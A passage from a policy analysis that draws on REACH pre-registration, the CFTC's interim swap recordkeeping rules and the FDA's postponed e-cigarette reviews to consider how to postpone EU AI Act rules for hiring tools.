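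Deciding what counts as one product would be harder. ECHA could match most entries by number, but some of the names it received didn't refer to any identifiable chemical. A software company could similarly register a "recruitment platform" in 2027 and claim in 2029 that the entry covered a new video interview tool. To prevent this, the register could require a separate entry for each version, with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software's files that changes if the files do. If a tool relies on another company's model, the fingerprint would cover only the tool provider's own files, so the entry would also have to name the model version.

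Companies that miss the filing date must also be able to meet the full duty. In 2008, a company that forgot to pre-register its solvent could look up in the law what a full dossier had to contain. An AI provider that missed a similar date in August 2026 would have had to meet the high-risk rules before the technical standards were ready, and might have had to withdraw its product. A filing condition therefore suits the exemption that begins in December 2027 better than the delay before it, if the standards are ready by then.

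## Derivatives in the United States: keeping records before the reporting rules exist

REACH pre-registration gave ECHA the names of companies but little evidence about their chemicals. When the United States began to regulate swaps in 2010, it first required companies to preserve evidence by keeping records of their contracts. They did not have to report those records until about two years later.

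A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate, an oil price or a borrower's default. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable rate in return.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the parties usually negotiated swaps privately, often on terms specific to one deal, and no authority had a full list of them. Regulators therefore couldn't look up who would lose money if a large bank failed. The data that could have revealed the danger was scattered across regulators and countries, according to *Disruptive Data*, a speech by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US regulator of swaps (O'Malia, 2014).

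### A duty to report with nowhere to report

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform, on 21 July 2010. It required companies to report every swap, including older swaps that were still running, to a "swap data repository". This was a new kind of registered organisation that would collect the details and make them available to regulators.

Congress made the duty to report older swaps effective immediately, although there were no registered repositories and the CFTC wasn't ready to receive the data. The CFTC also had almost a year to write the rules on who counted as a swap dealer. The act set two conflicting deadlines for these reports, one about a year and a half after the law passed.

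Congress gave the CFTC 90 days to issue an interim rule. The CFTC published it on day 85 in the Federal Register (2010), the US government's official journal. The rule took effect the same day, 14 October, and the CFTC asked for comments afterwards. The rule reconciled the deadlines by separating two duties that the act had combined. Companies had to keep their data from the day the law passed, but didn't have to report it until there was somewhere to send it.

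### What companies had to keep

The October rule covered swaps signed before 21 July 2010 that were still running on that date. One section of the act could be read as covering expired swaps too, but the CFTC rejected that reading. That reading would have required reports on every swap since the first, which financial historians believe the World Bank and IBM signed in 1981, and many companies no longer had the files.

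For each swap the rule covered, companies were to keep:

- any information needed to identify and value it
- the date and time of the deal
- information about the price
- whether a clearing house had accepted it, and which one
- any changes to the terms
- the final confirmation, the document in which the parties set out what they agreed

Companies could keep all of this "in its existing format", so a bank could leave a paper confirmation in its filing cabinet. Nobody had to create new records or fill gaps in old ones, so the CFTC expected the costs to be small.

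The reports due later only had to include a copy of the confirmation and, if the company knew it, the time of the deal. They were due 60 days after a suitable repository opened or on the date in the permanent rules, whichever came first. But from the first day, the CFTC could request any information about a swap, including summaries such as how many swaps a dealer had signed and with whom. South Korea's ministry has largely given up this power during its grace period for AI.

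The legal basis for keeping records was somewhat weak. Dodd-Frank didn't expressly require it for these swaps, so the CFTC reasoned that a company that must report something later has to keep it now. The CFTC listed the records in a note to the rule, and the note says that companies "should" retain them. A legislature that wants companies to keep AI logs during a postponement could avoid this uncertainty by writing "must" into the law.

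### Swaps signed while the rules were unfinished

The October rule didn't cover swaps signed after 21 July 2010, and Congress hadn't asked for an interim rule on them. The CFTC published one anyway on 17 December. Its *Reporting Certain Post-Enactment Swap Transactions* (2010) argues that any delay would probably cause "a substantial loss of significant swap data". All five commissioners voted for it, including O'Malia, who later became a prominent critic of the agency's data rules.

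The list of records was nearly the same, with contract size and payment information added. The rule came almost five months after the law, and companies only had to keep the records they still had. If a company threw away its file on an August swap in November, before the rule came out, the CFTC had to accept that the file was gone.

This second rule is the closest precedent for logging during an AI postponement, because it preserved evidence about business companies did while the main rules were unfinished. The AI Act has no such rule for hiring tools, since its logging duties do not apply until December 2027.

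Companies complained that the CFTC was telling them to keep records of swaps before it had finished defining "swap." Some wanted a precise list of what to keep, and others asked for protection if they made an honest mistake. These were fair requests, but Dodd-Frank's basic definition was enough to start with. A bank unsure whether an unusual contract counted as a swap could keep the file at little cost. The CFTC waited for the detailed definitions before it required reports, where a mistake would have been more expensive.

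### From filing cabinets to data fields

The CFTC's permanent rule for these older contracts, *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012), calls them "historical swaps". Its requirements depend on whether a swap was still running on 25 April 2011, when the CFTC published its proposal and companies could first see exactly which details it wanted.

| | Ended before 25 April 2011 | Still running on or after that date |
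|---|---|---|
| What to keep | Whatever the company had when the interim rule appeared, or obtained later | A list of basic terms, as far as the company had them, plus the confirmation and related agreements if it had them |
| Format of the records | Any | Electronic for dealers, unless the records existed only on paper; either for smaller companies |
| Report | Once, in any format | Electronic, in set data fields, with updates if no clearing house was involved |
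| How long to keep them | Five years after the swap ends | Five years after the swap ends |

Suppose a bank and a manufacturer signed a ten-year interest rate swap in 2008. From October 2010, the bank had to keep its records of the swap. When dealers began reporting interest rate swaps on 31 December 2012, it had to report the basic terms to a repository. It then had to report changes until the swap ended in 2018 and keep the records until 2023.

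The interim rules set a minimum for the records the CFTC could later demand. If the bank had the confirmation on 14 October 2010, it had to keep it. It couldn't excuse a missing file by saying that the permanent rule only came in 2012.

The CFTC could require much less from organisations that its interim rules had not covered. When a clearing house accepts a swap, it replaces the original contract with two new ones, one with each party. The interim rules didn't tell clearing houses to keep a record linking the old contract to the new ones, so by 2012 some of them might not have been able to match them. The CFTC therefore didn't require updates on historical swaps that had gone through a clearing house. It also didn't make trading platforms and clearing houses file the first reports, because nobody had told them to keep the data.

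Even companies that had received the warning lost some information. A group of currency dealers told the CFTC that companies might have lost files when they upgraded or replaced their computer systems. Banks that had taken over other banks didn't always have complete records of the swaps they had acquired. Some companies had never recorded the time of a deal, and the CFTC dropped that requirement for them because it didn't want anyone to invent a time years later.

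### Data that the CFTC could not use

The CFTC had several uses in mind for the preserved records. *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (Gensler, 2012), a statement by the agency's chairman, expected them to help give regulators "a complete picture of the swaps market". The rule mentions investigations, reports to Congress and comparisons of the market before and after the reform. The CFTC also wanted to reconstruct the sequence of deals between the passage of the law and the start of reporting. *Speech by Commissioner Scott D. O’Malia* (O’Malia, 2013) describes the purpose more simply as finding the risks that companies already carried.

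The CFTC could not carry out most of these plans when the reports first arrived. In March 2013, O'Malia told an audience of compliance officers and lawyers that the data was "not usable in its current form" (O'Malia 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*). More than 70 dealers were reporting in more than 70 formats. The rules required over a thousand data fields for each swap, many of which arrived empty, and the agency's programs crashed when they tried to load the files.

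Staff had told him that they couldn't find the "London Whale" in the data, a JPMorgan trader whose enormous positions in credit derivatives had cost the bank billions of dollars in 2012. He built up those positions during the period that the December rule covered, so the bank presumably had the records. The CFTC had made sure that such evidence would survive, but it couldn't identify even these well-known trades.

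O'Malia blamed the permanent rules, which specified what companies had to report but left the format to the repositories. A repository could accept several formats, as the CFTC (2012) explained when it approved the rule for historical swaps, and each dealer kept using its own internal terms. The interim rules were not to blame, because they had only required companies to keep their records and the problem affected new swaps as much as old ones.

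A year later the CFTC still couldn't combine the data to measure risk. According to O'Malia, its staff had to log in to each repository separately and scroll through many columns, sometimes 200 or more, for every swap. Two economists worked full-time to produce one weekly report. O'Malia had reason to describe the situation starkly, because he often criticised how the agency had carried out Dodd-Frank and was asking for more money for technology, but the agency's later decisions support his account.

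Staff published guidance on 30 standard data elements for one type of credit swap in August 2013. In 2017, the CFTC began a wider review to obtain "accurate, complete, and high quality data" and to reduce the number of items companies had to report (CFTC, 2017). The main correction came in November 2020, when the CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020) simplified reporting and finally defined a standard set of data elements. A companion rule, *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (CFTC, 2020), changed how repositories and companies check that the data is correct.

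The CFTC also abolished an optional type of report that had filled the databases with duplicates, often without adding any new information, according to a commissioner's statement in the Federal Register (2020). Companies initially had until May 2022 to comply with most of the changes (*Effective Date and Compliance Deadlines Set for CFTC Amendments*), almost twelve years after Dodd-Frank.

### The price of a common format

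In 2012 the CFTC estimated what its rule for historical swaps would cost each company, as a one-time expense.

| Task | Dealer or other major participant | Smaller company that reports for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the old records | $22,172 | Nothing |
| Entering them in the required data fields | $20,169 | $4,191 |
| Adding company identifiers | $29,681 | $18,481 |

For a dealer, making the records comparable cost more than twice as much as storing them. A smaller company paid only to make its records comparable, because it could leave its files where they were. These estimates are rough, and none of the companies that complained about costs offered figures of their own. The estimates also exclude the years of work that the CFTC and the industry later spent repairing the data.

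The identifiers were the most expensive item, but probably also the most useful. If one bank lists a customer as "Northern Rail" and another lists it as "NR Holdings", a computer will count two customers, and a regulator won't notice that the company has made the same bet with both banks. A shared code for each company solves this, even if the rest of the file is untidy.

Some energy companies asked to send scanned contracts instead of filling in data fields. The CFTC allowed this only for swaps that had ended before April 2011, because nobody can search scans or add up the amounts in them. An investigator who already knows which contract to look at can use a scan, but scans are of little help in searching thousands of contracts for another position as large as the London Whale's.

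The CFTC was still right not to wait for a common format in 2010. It had 90 days and no repositories, and it took ten years to settle on a standard set of data elements. If companies had been free to delete their files until then, little would have been left to standardise. Its mistake was leaving formats to others in 2012, after it had had almost two years to think about them. It could have required a common format for a few essential items, such as the parties, date, type of swap and amount, and let companies keep everything else as it was.

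### Logs that nobody designed for inspection

A legislature could do the same for AI by telling companies, on the day it postpones the main rules, to stop deleting the logs they already have. The cost would be harder to predict than for swaps, because a busy AI system may create a record for every request and storage costs grow with use. Personal data is also a bigger problem than it was for swaps, which mostly concern companies, so the law would need to set an end date, restrict who may open the files and let employers remove details that an investigation wouldn't need. Because nobody designed these logs for inspection, some will lack the applicant's score or the model version, just as some dealers couldn't supply the time of a deal. The legislature should therefore name a few items that companies must keep if their systems already produce them, such as the time, the model version, the result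 and a code for the application. The order should also cover everyone who holds part of the record, including the employer, the provider of the tool and the developer of the underlying model. Otherwise, one of them may not keep the part that connects the others, as the CFTC found with the clearing houses.

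## E-cigarettes in the United States: registration kept, safety review postponed

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, began collecting the names of e-cigarette manufacturers and lists of their products and ingredients, but it let companies put off the review that the law requires before sale. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of high school students who vaped more than doubled. When the review deadline arrived in 2020, companies applied for millions of products.

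### The 2016 rule

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA immediate power over cigarettes and three other kinds of tobacco, and let it extend that power to other tobacco products by regulation. The agency took until May 2016 to do this for e-cigarettes, cigars and several other products. The regulation, *Deeming Tobacco Products* (FDA, 2016), took effect on 8 August 2016.

The act's most demanding requirement is review before sale. It applies to any "new" tobacco product, defined as one that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. The manufacturer normally has to show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch or quit against the people, including teenagers, who might start. A company can take an easier route if its product is substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007, but the FDA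 had found only one e-cigarette from that time that might qualify as a basis for comparison.

Nearly every e-cigarette therefore became illegal to sell on the day the rule took effect. The FDA didn't want to force them all off the market, so it promised not to enforce the review requirement against products already on sale that day. Most e-cigarette makers had 24 months to apply, and the FDA gave itself another 12 months to decide. Products launched later needed authorisation before they could be sold. Legally this was a delay in enforcement, like South Korea's for its AI rules, and the FDA kept its power over every product. Under the AI Act's cut-off rule, by contrast, authorities lose most of their power over older hiring tools.

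The FDA's first draft proposed tolerating products for as long as their applications were pending. After 24 health organisations objected, the agency conceded that open-ended tolerance could put young people at risk, and set an end date. It also rejected a suggestion that e-cigarettes could skip the review because the rule's other duties would bring most of the benefits, calling review "especially critical" for a technology that was changing quickly and attracting young people.

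### The duties that stayed

| Duty | Original date |
|---|---|
| No sales to anyone under 18, no free samples | 8 August 2016 |
| No claims of lower risk without the FDA's permission | 8 August 2016 |
| Registration of US factories, with a list of their products | End of 2016 |
| Ingredient lists | February 2017 (August 2017 for small manufacturers) |
| Warning that nicotine is addictive | May 2018 |
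| Application for review, for most e-cigarettes | August 2018 |
| End of tolerance for products without authorisation | August 2019 |
| Reports on harmful chemicals in the product | August 2019 |

The FDA kept lighter duties, such as registration, close to schedule. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA extends registration deadline* (2016) says existing manufacturers had until 30 June 2017 to register, six months later than planned. Companies that started production on or after 8 August 2016 had to register immediately, according to *FDA's Establishment Registration and Product Listing Deadline Fast Approaching*, a notice from the law firm Keller and Heckman.

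The agency also postponed the submission of most company documents on health effects, but told manufacturers and importers to keep all such documents they had produced since June 2009. A company that failed to keep them after the rule appeared, and so couldn't submit them later, would be breaking the law. This requirement was firmer than the CFTC's note that companies "should" keep their swap records.

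However, foreign factories didn't have to register until the FDA issued a further rule. This left a large gap in the register because, as commenters had pointed out, many of the newer products came from abroad.

The FDA also turned down two suggestions that would have made the waiting period more useful. Some commenters wanted to give extra time only to companies that met all their other duties, such as ingredient reporting, because they had seen many tobacco companies wait until the last day to meet an earlier deadline, in March 2011. The FDA answered that it had since cleared the resulting backlog of regular reports, and that its staggered deadlines would spread out the work. Another commenter proposed a label telling buyers that the FDA had not yet evaluated the product. The agency had no evidence that this would protect public health, and worried that it would confuse people.

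### To 2022 and back to 2020

| Decision | Deadline to apply | How long a product could stay on sale after applying |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of May 2016 | August 2018 | Until August 2019 |
| FDA guidance of May 2017 | November 2018 | Until November 2019 |
| FDA guidance of August 2017 | 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Court order of July 2019 | 2020 | One year |

The second guidance of 2017 gave e-cigarette makers almost four more years to submit applications. It also restored the open-ended tolerance the FDA had rejected a year earlier. The agency wanted time to write rules on what an application must contain and to develop product standards. It also thought e-cigarettes might help adults who couldn't otherwise quit smoking, and that a sudden shortage might send some of them back to cigarettes.

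The American Academy of Pediatrics, other health organisations and several individual doctors sued in 2018. Their *Complaint* (American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's copy) argues that Congress had made review a condition of sale. It also argues that the FDA had exempted a whole industry for up to six years after the rule took effect, and in practice indefinitely, without first asking for public comments.

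The FDA replied that an agency may choose when to enforce a law and that courts can't review the choice. On 15 May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm disagreed. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings*, written by lawyers in the field, explains that he regarded a "wholesale suspension" of the filing and approval requirements as an amendment or repeal of the 2016 rule. An agency can decide not to enforce a requirement against a particular shop, but it needs public consultation to suspend the requirement for everyone. The American Lung Association's *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes*, a statement by one of the plaintiffs, quotes his view that the FDA had given manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law".

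The court then had to choose a new deadline, because the old ones had passed. The health organisations asked for 120 days. The FDA warned that this would abruptly clear the market of e-cigarettes and overwhelm its staff with poor applications, and suggested ten months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland adopted the FDA's ten months in its ruling of 12 July 2019, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*.

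Manufacturers had argued that they couldn't finish their applications until the FDA issued detailed rules. AI companies made a similar argument about harmonised standards in Europe. Judge Grimm called the manufacturers' argument disingenuous, and the FDA didn't support it either. The statute already listed what an application needed, the agency had published guidance, and since 2013 it had authorised more than a thousand tobacco products without the rules. The manufacturers' point about testing was better, since there were too few accredited laboratories and small companies couldn't do the tests themselves. But Grimm saw "a shockingly low rate of filings" even though the industry included some wealthy companies, and he concluded that manufacturers would keep stalling without a deadline.

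### Vaping in high schools

The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks American students whether they have used tobacco products in the past 30 days. *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Gentzke and colleagues, 2018) reported that 11.7% of high school students, about 1.73 million, used e-cigarettes in 2017. *Vital Signs* (Gentzke, Creamer and colleagues, 2019) reported 20.8% for 2018. A chart of the survey results by ALCS, part of the tobacco group Altria, shows that the figure reached 27.5% in 2019.

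| Year | High school students who vaped in the past 30 days |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 13.4% |
| 2016 | 11.3% |
| 2017 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2022 | 14.1% |
| 2024 | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 7.1% |

The dates in the FDA's earlier plan suggest that the August 2017 guidance had a limited direct effect on the increase, although the timing fits and Grimm thought that the delay had made matters worse. Under the May 2017 deadlines, a company could have sold an existing e-cigarette without applying until November 2018, and with a pending application until November 2019. Most of the increase up to 2018 would therefore have happened anyway. In 2019 the earlier deadline would have removed only products whose makers had not applied, and the most successful companies could have afforded to apply.

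The guidance may still have had an indirect effect. A company that expects to defend its product before the FDA in 2018 has a reason to avoid sweet flavours and advertising aimed at teenagers, and to find out who is buying. That reason is much weaker if the deadline is in 2022. The FDA told the court there was substantial evidence that manufacturers had specifically targeted young people, including with fruit and candy flavours. It is impossible to tell from the survey how many students would have stayed away from e-cigarettes if the deadline had not moved.

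Vaping was popular among high school students before the FDA had any power over e-cigarettes. *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Arrazola, Singh et al., 2015) found that 13.4% of them vaped in 2014, and a later report of the same name (Jamal, Gentzke et al., 2017) found that 11.3% did in 2016. The FDA took seven years to extend the 2009 act to e-cigarettes, and this delay probably mattered more than the guidance, because it allowed a large market to form that the agency then felt unable to close.

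A review requirement may change little unless the ban on unapproved products is enforced. Canada's health ministry had approved no e-cigarettes containing nicotine, but FDA cited a 2015 study in which Canadians used e-cigarettes at about the same rate as Americans.

The later decline doesn't follow the progress of the reviews closely either. Jamal, Park-Lee and Birdsey describe a one-year fall from 10.0% to 7.8% in their report on the 2024 survey, *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*. FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026) gives 7.1% for 2025, or 1.13 million students. Many unauthorised products were still on sale over those years. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids points out that the fall from 2024 to 2025 was not statistically significant for middle and high school students combined.

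### What the lists did for the FDA

By July 2019 the FDA had sent warning letters about some products that came onto the market after the August 2016 cut-off. They included e-liquids (the flavoured fluids that e-cigarettes heat) with names such as "Cereal Treats Loopz" and "Heavy Custard Unicorn Cake". It is unclear whether the agency found the products through the product lists or in some other way, such as seeing them on sale.

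The lists were poorly timed for enforcing the cut-off. Existing manufacturers had until the end of June 2017 to submit their first lists, more than ten months after the date that separated tolerated products from illegal ones. A listed product might have been on sale since 2015 or only since the previous month, and an inspector would still have needed invoices or old advertisements to tell which. EU authorities will have the same trouble with hiring tools that providers claim to have launched before December 2027.

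The registration gap for foreign factories mattered more as the market changed. In 2020 the FDA made flavoured e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges an enforcement priority, because students overwhelmingly preferred them. Use of flavoured disposables then increased. In the 2025 survey, 66.3% of the students who vaped mostly used disposables, and 12.0% mostly used cartridges or similar pods. They named Geek Bar most often, at 64.1%, followed by Elf Bar. Both brands are Chinese, so a register of American factories would have done little to help trace them.

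The FDA knew in 2016 that the contents of some e-cigarettes differed from their labels, and a manufacturer that mislabels a bottle may also send the agency an inaccurate ingredient list. Even an accurate list can't show whether a mango flavour attracts more teenagers than smokers, a question companies have to address in an application for review.

The biggest problem was that the FDA could do little with what it learned. Its simplest ground for removing an e-cigarette was lack of authorisation, and it had promised not to use that ground against products on sale before the cut-off. It could still act against false health claims or sales to children, but the lists gave it no grounds to stop a registered company from selling an accurately labelled, candy-flavoured e-cigarette that was popular in schools.

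A review can change the product itself. In May 2026 the agency authorised four e-cigarette pods from the company Glas, two of them the first in flavours other than tobacco or menthol. According to FDA (2026), buyers must prove their age with an official identity document and connect the device to a phone, and the device stops working away from the phone. Glas must also report to the FDA on how well its measures against youth use work. Product listing alone would not have required a manufacturer to develop such a lock.

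### Millions of applications

According to the court, the 2016 rule covered about 25,000 new tobacco products when it took effect, including cigars and pipe tobacco. In 2020 companies submitted applications for millions. The act's definition of a product explains part of the difference. A vape shop that mixes its own e-liquids counts as a manufacturer, and the FDA told commenters that it couldn't let companies cover variations with a short supplement to an existing authorisation, as they can for medicines. A shop with 40 flavours in five nicotine strengths would have to put 200 products through review. Companies could also keep selling a product for up to another year if they applied, so those in doubt had good reason to apply for everything they sold. European chemical companies behaved similarly when they pre-registered the EU's entire inventory.

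The FDA had little experience with reviews on this scale. Between 2013 and mid-2019, it issued 1,070 authorisations for products equivalent to older ones, but only 12 through the full review that most e-cigarettes would need.

The FDA reduced its backlog partly by turning away applications before any scientific review. Its *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) gives examples of what these applications lacked, such as a full identification of the product or information on all its ingredients. Manufacturers were supposed to have sent the agency product and ingredient lists years earlier. If the FDA had made those lists a condition of the extra time, as commenters on its draft rule had proposed, it could have found some of these gaps before the applications arrived.

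*US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned FDA decisions, made after scientific review, that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The court found that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban". If the agency has to review all the products again, spending one minute on each would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

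By May 2026 the FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarette products and 26 nicotine pouches, small bags that users place under the lip, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026). There is no comparable official count of unauthorised products on sale, though health organisations speak of "thousands". Nobody has a better number nine years after the first product lists were due, and this is perhaps the clearest sign of how little the lists covered.

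Law-abiding companies also have reason to complain. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* describes a challenge by subsidiaries of the large tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds. The subsidiaries claim that the FDA takes years longer than the law allows to review their products, while illegal Chinese products flood the market.

### Open-ended tolerance again

In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would generally not prioritise enforcement against an unauthorised e-cigarette or nicotine pouch if its application had passed the first checks and was still pending. For flavours other than tobacco, the agency must also have found that the application contains the data needed for a decision. The policy does not cover products that look like toys or show cartoon characters. The FDA said it "lacks the resources" to pursue every unauthorised product.

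The policy is better designed than the 2017 tolerance, because a company has to submit a reasonably complete application before it benefits. The FDA plans a public list of the tolerated products, so shopkeepers will be able to check new brands against it. But the tolerance again has no end date, and its conditions cover only applications submitted since November 2021. A company that met the court's 2020 deadline and is still waiting for an answer apparently has to apply again to qualify.

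The FDA again skipped public comment, although doing so had helped defeat the 2017 guidance. The Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) cites two employees who said some officials responsible for enforcing the vaping rules learned of the policy only the night before.

Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026) reports that paediatricians and health organisations sued in July in the same Maryland court. They argue that the policy could let thousands of unauthorised products stay on sale indefinitely, and that the public list would help companies sell them. The second argument resembles the worry that people will mistake an entry in an AI register for official approval. The list would be safer if it stated next to each product that the FDA had not authorised it and might still refuse to.

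### Could authorities face the same backlog with AI?

Most providers of hiring tools will assess their own products, so the EU will not have millions of tools waiting for approval in December 2027. The shortage of reviewers will appear later, when an authority wants to check whether those assessments are sound. A small team might examine 20 tools a year. If there are 200 on the market, it would need ten years to review each one once, and many will have changed by then.

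The number also depends on how the authority counts. One provider may sell a hiring tool to 500 employers, each with its own settings and ranking criteria. If every version needed a separate check, the authority would soon be in the FDA's position. It could start with the version most employers use, but it would have to ask the provider which one that is.
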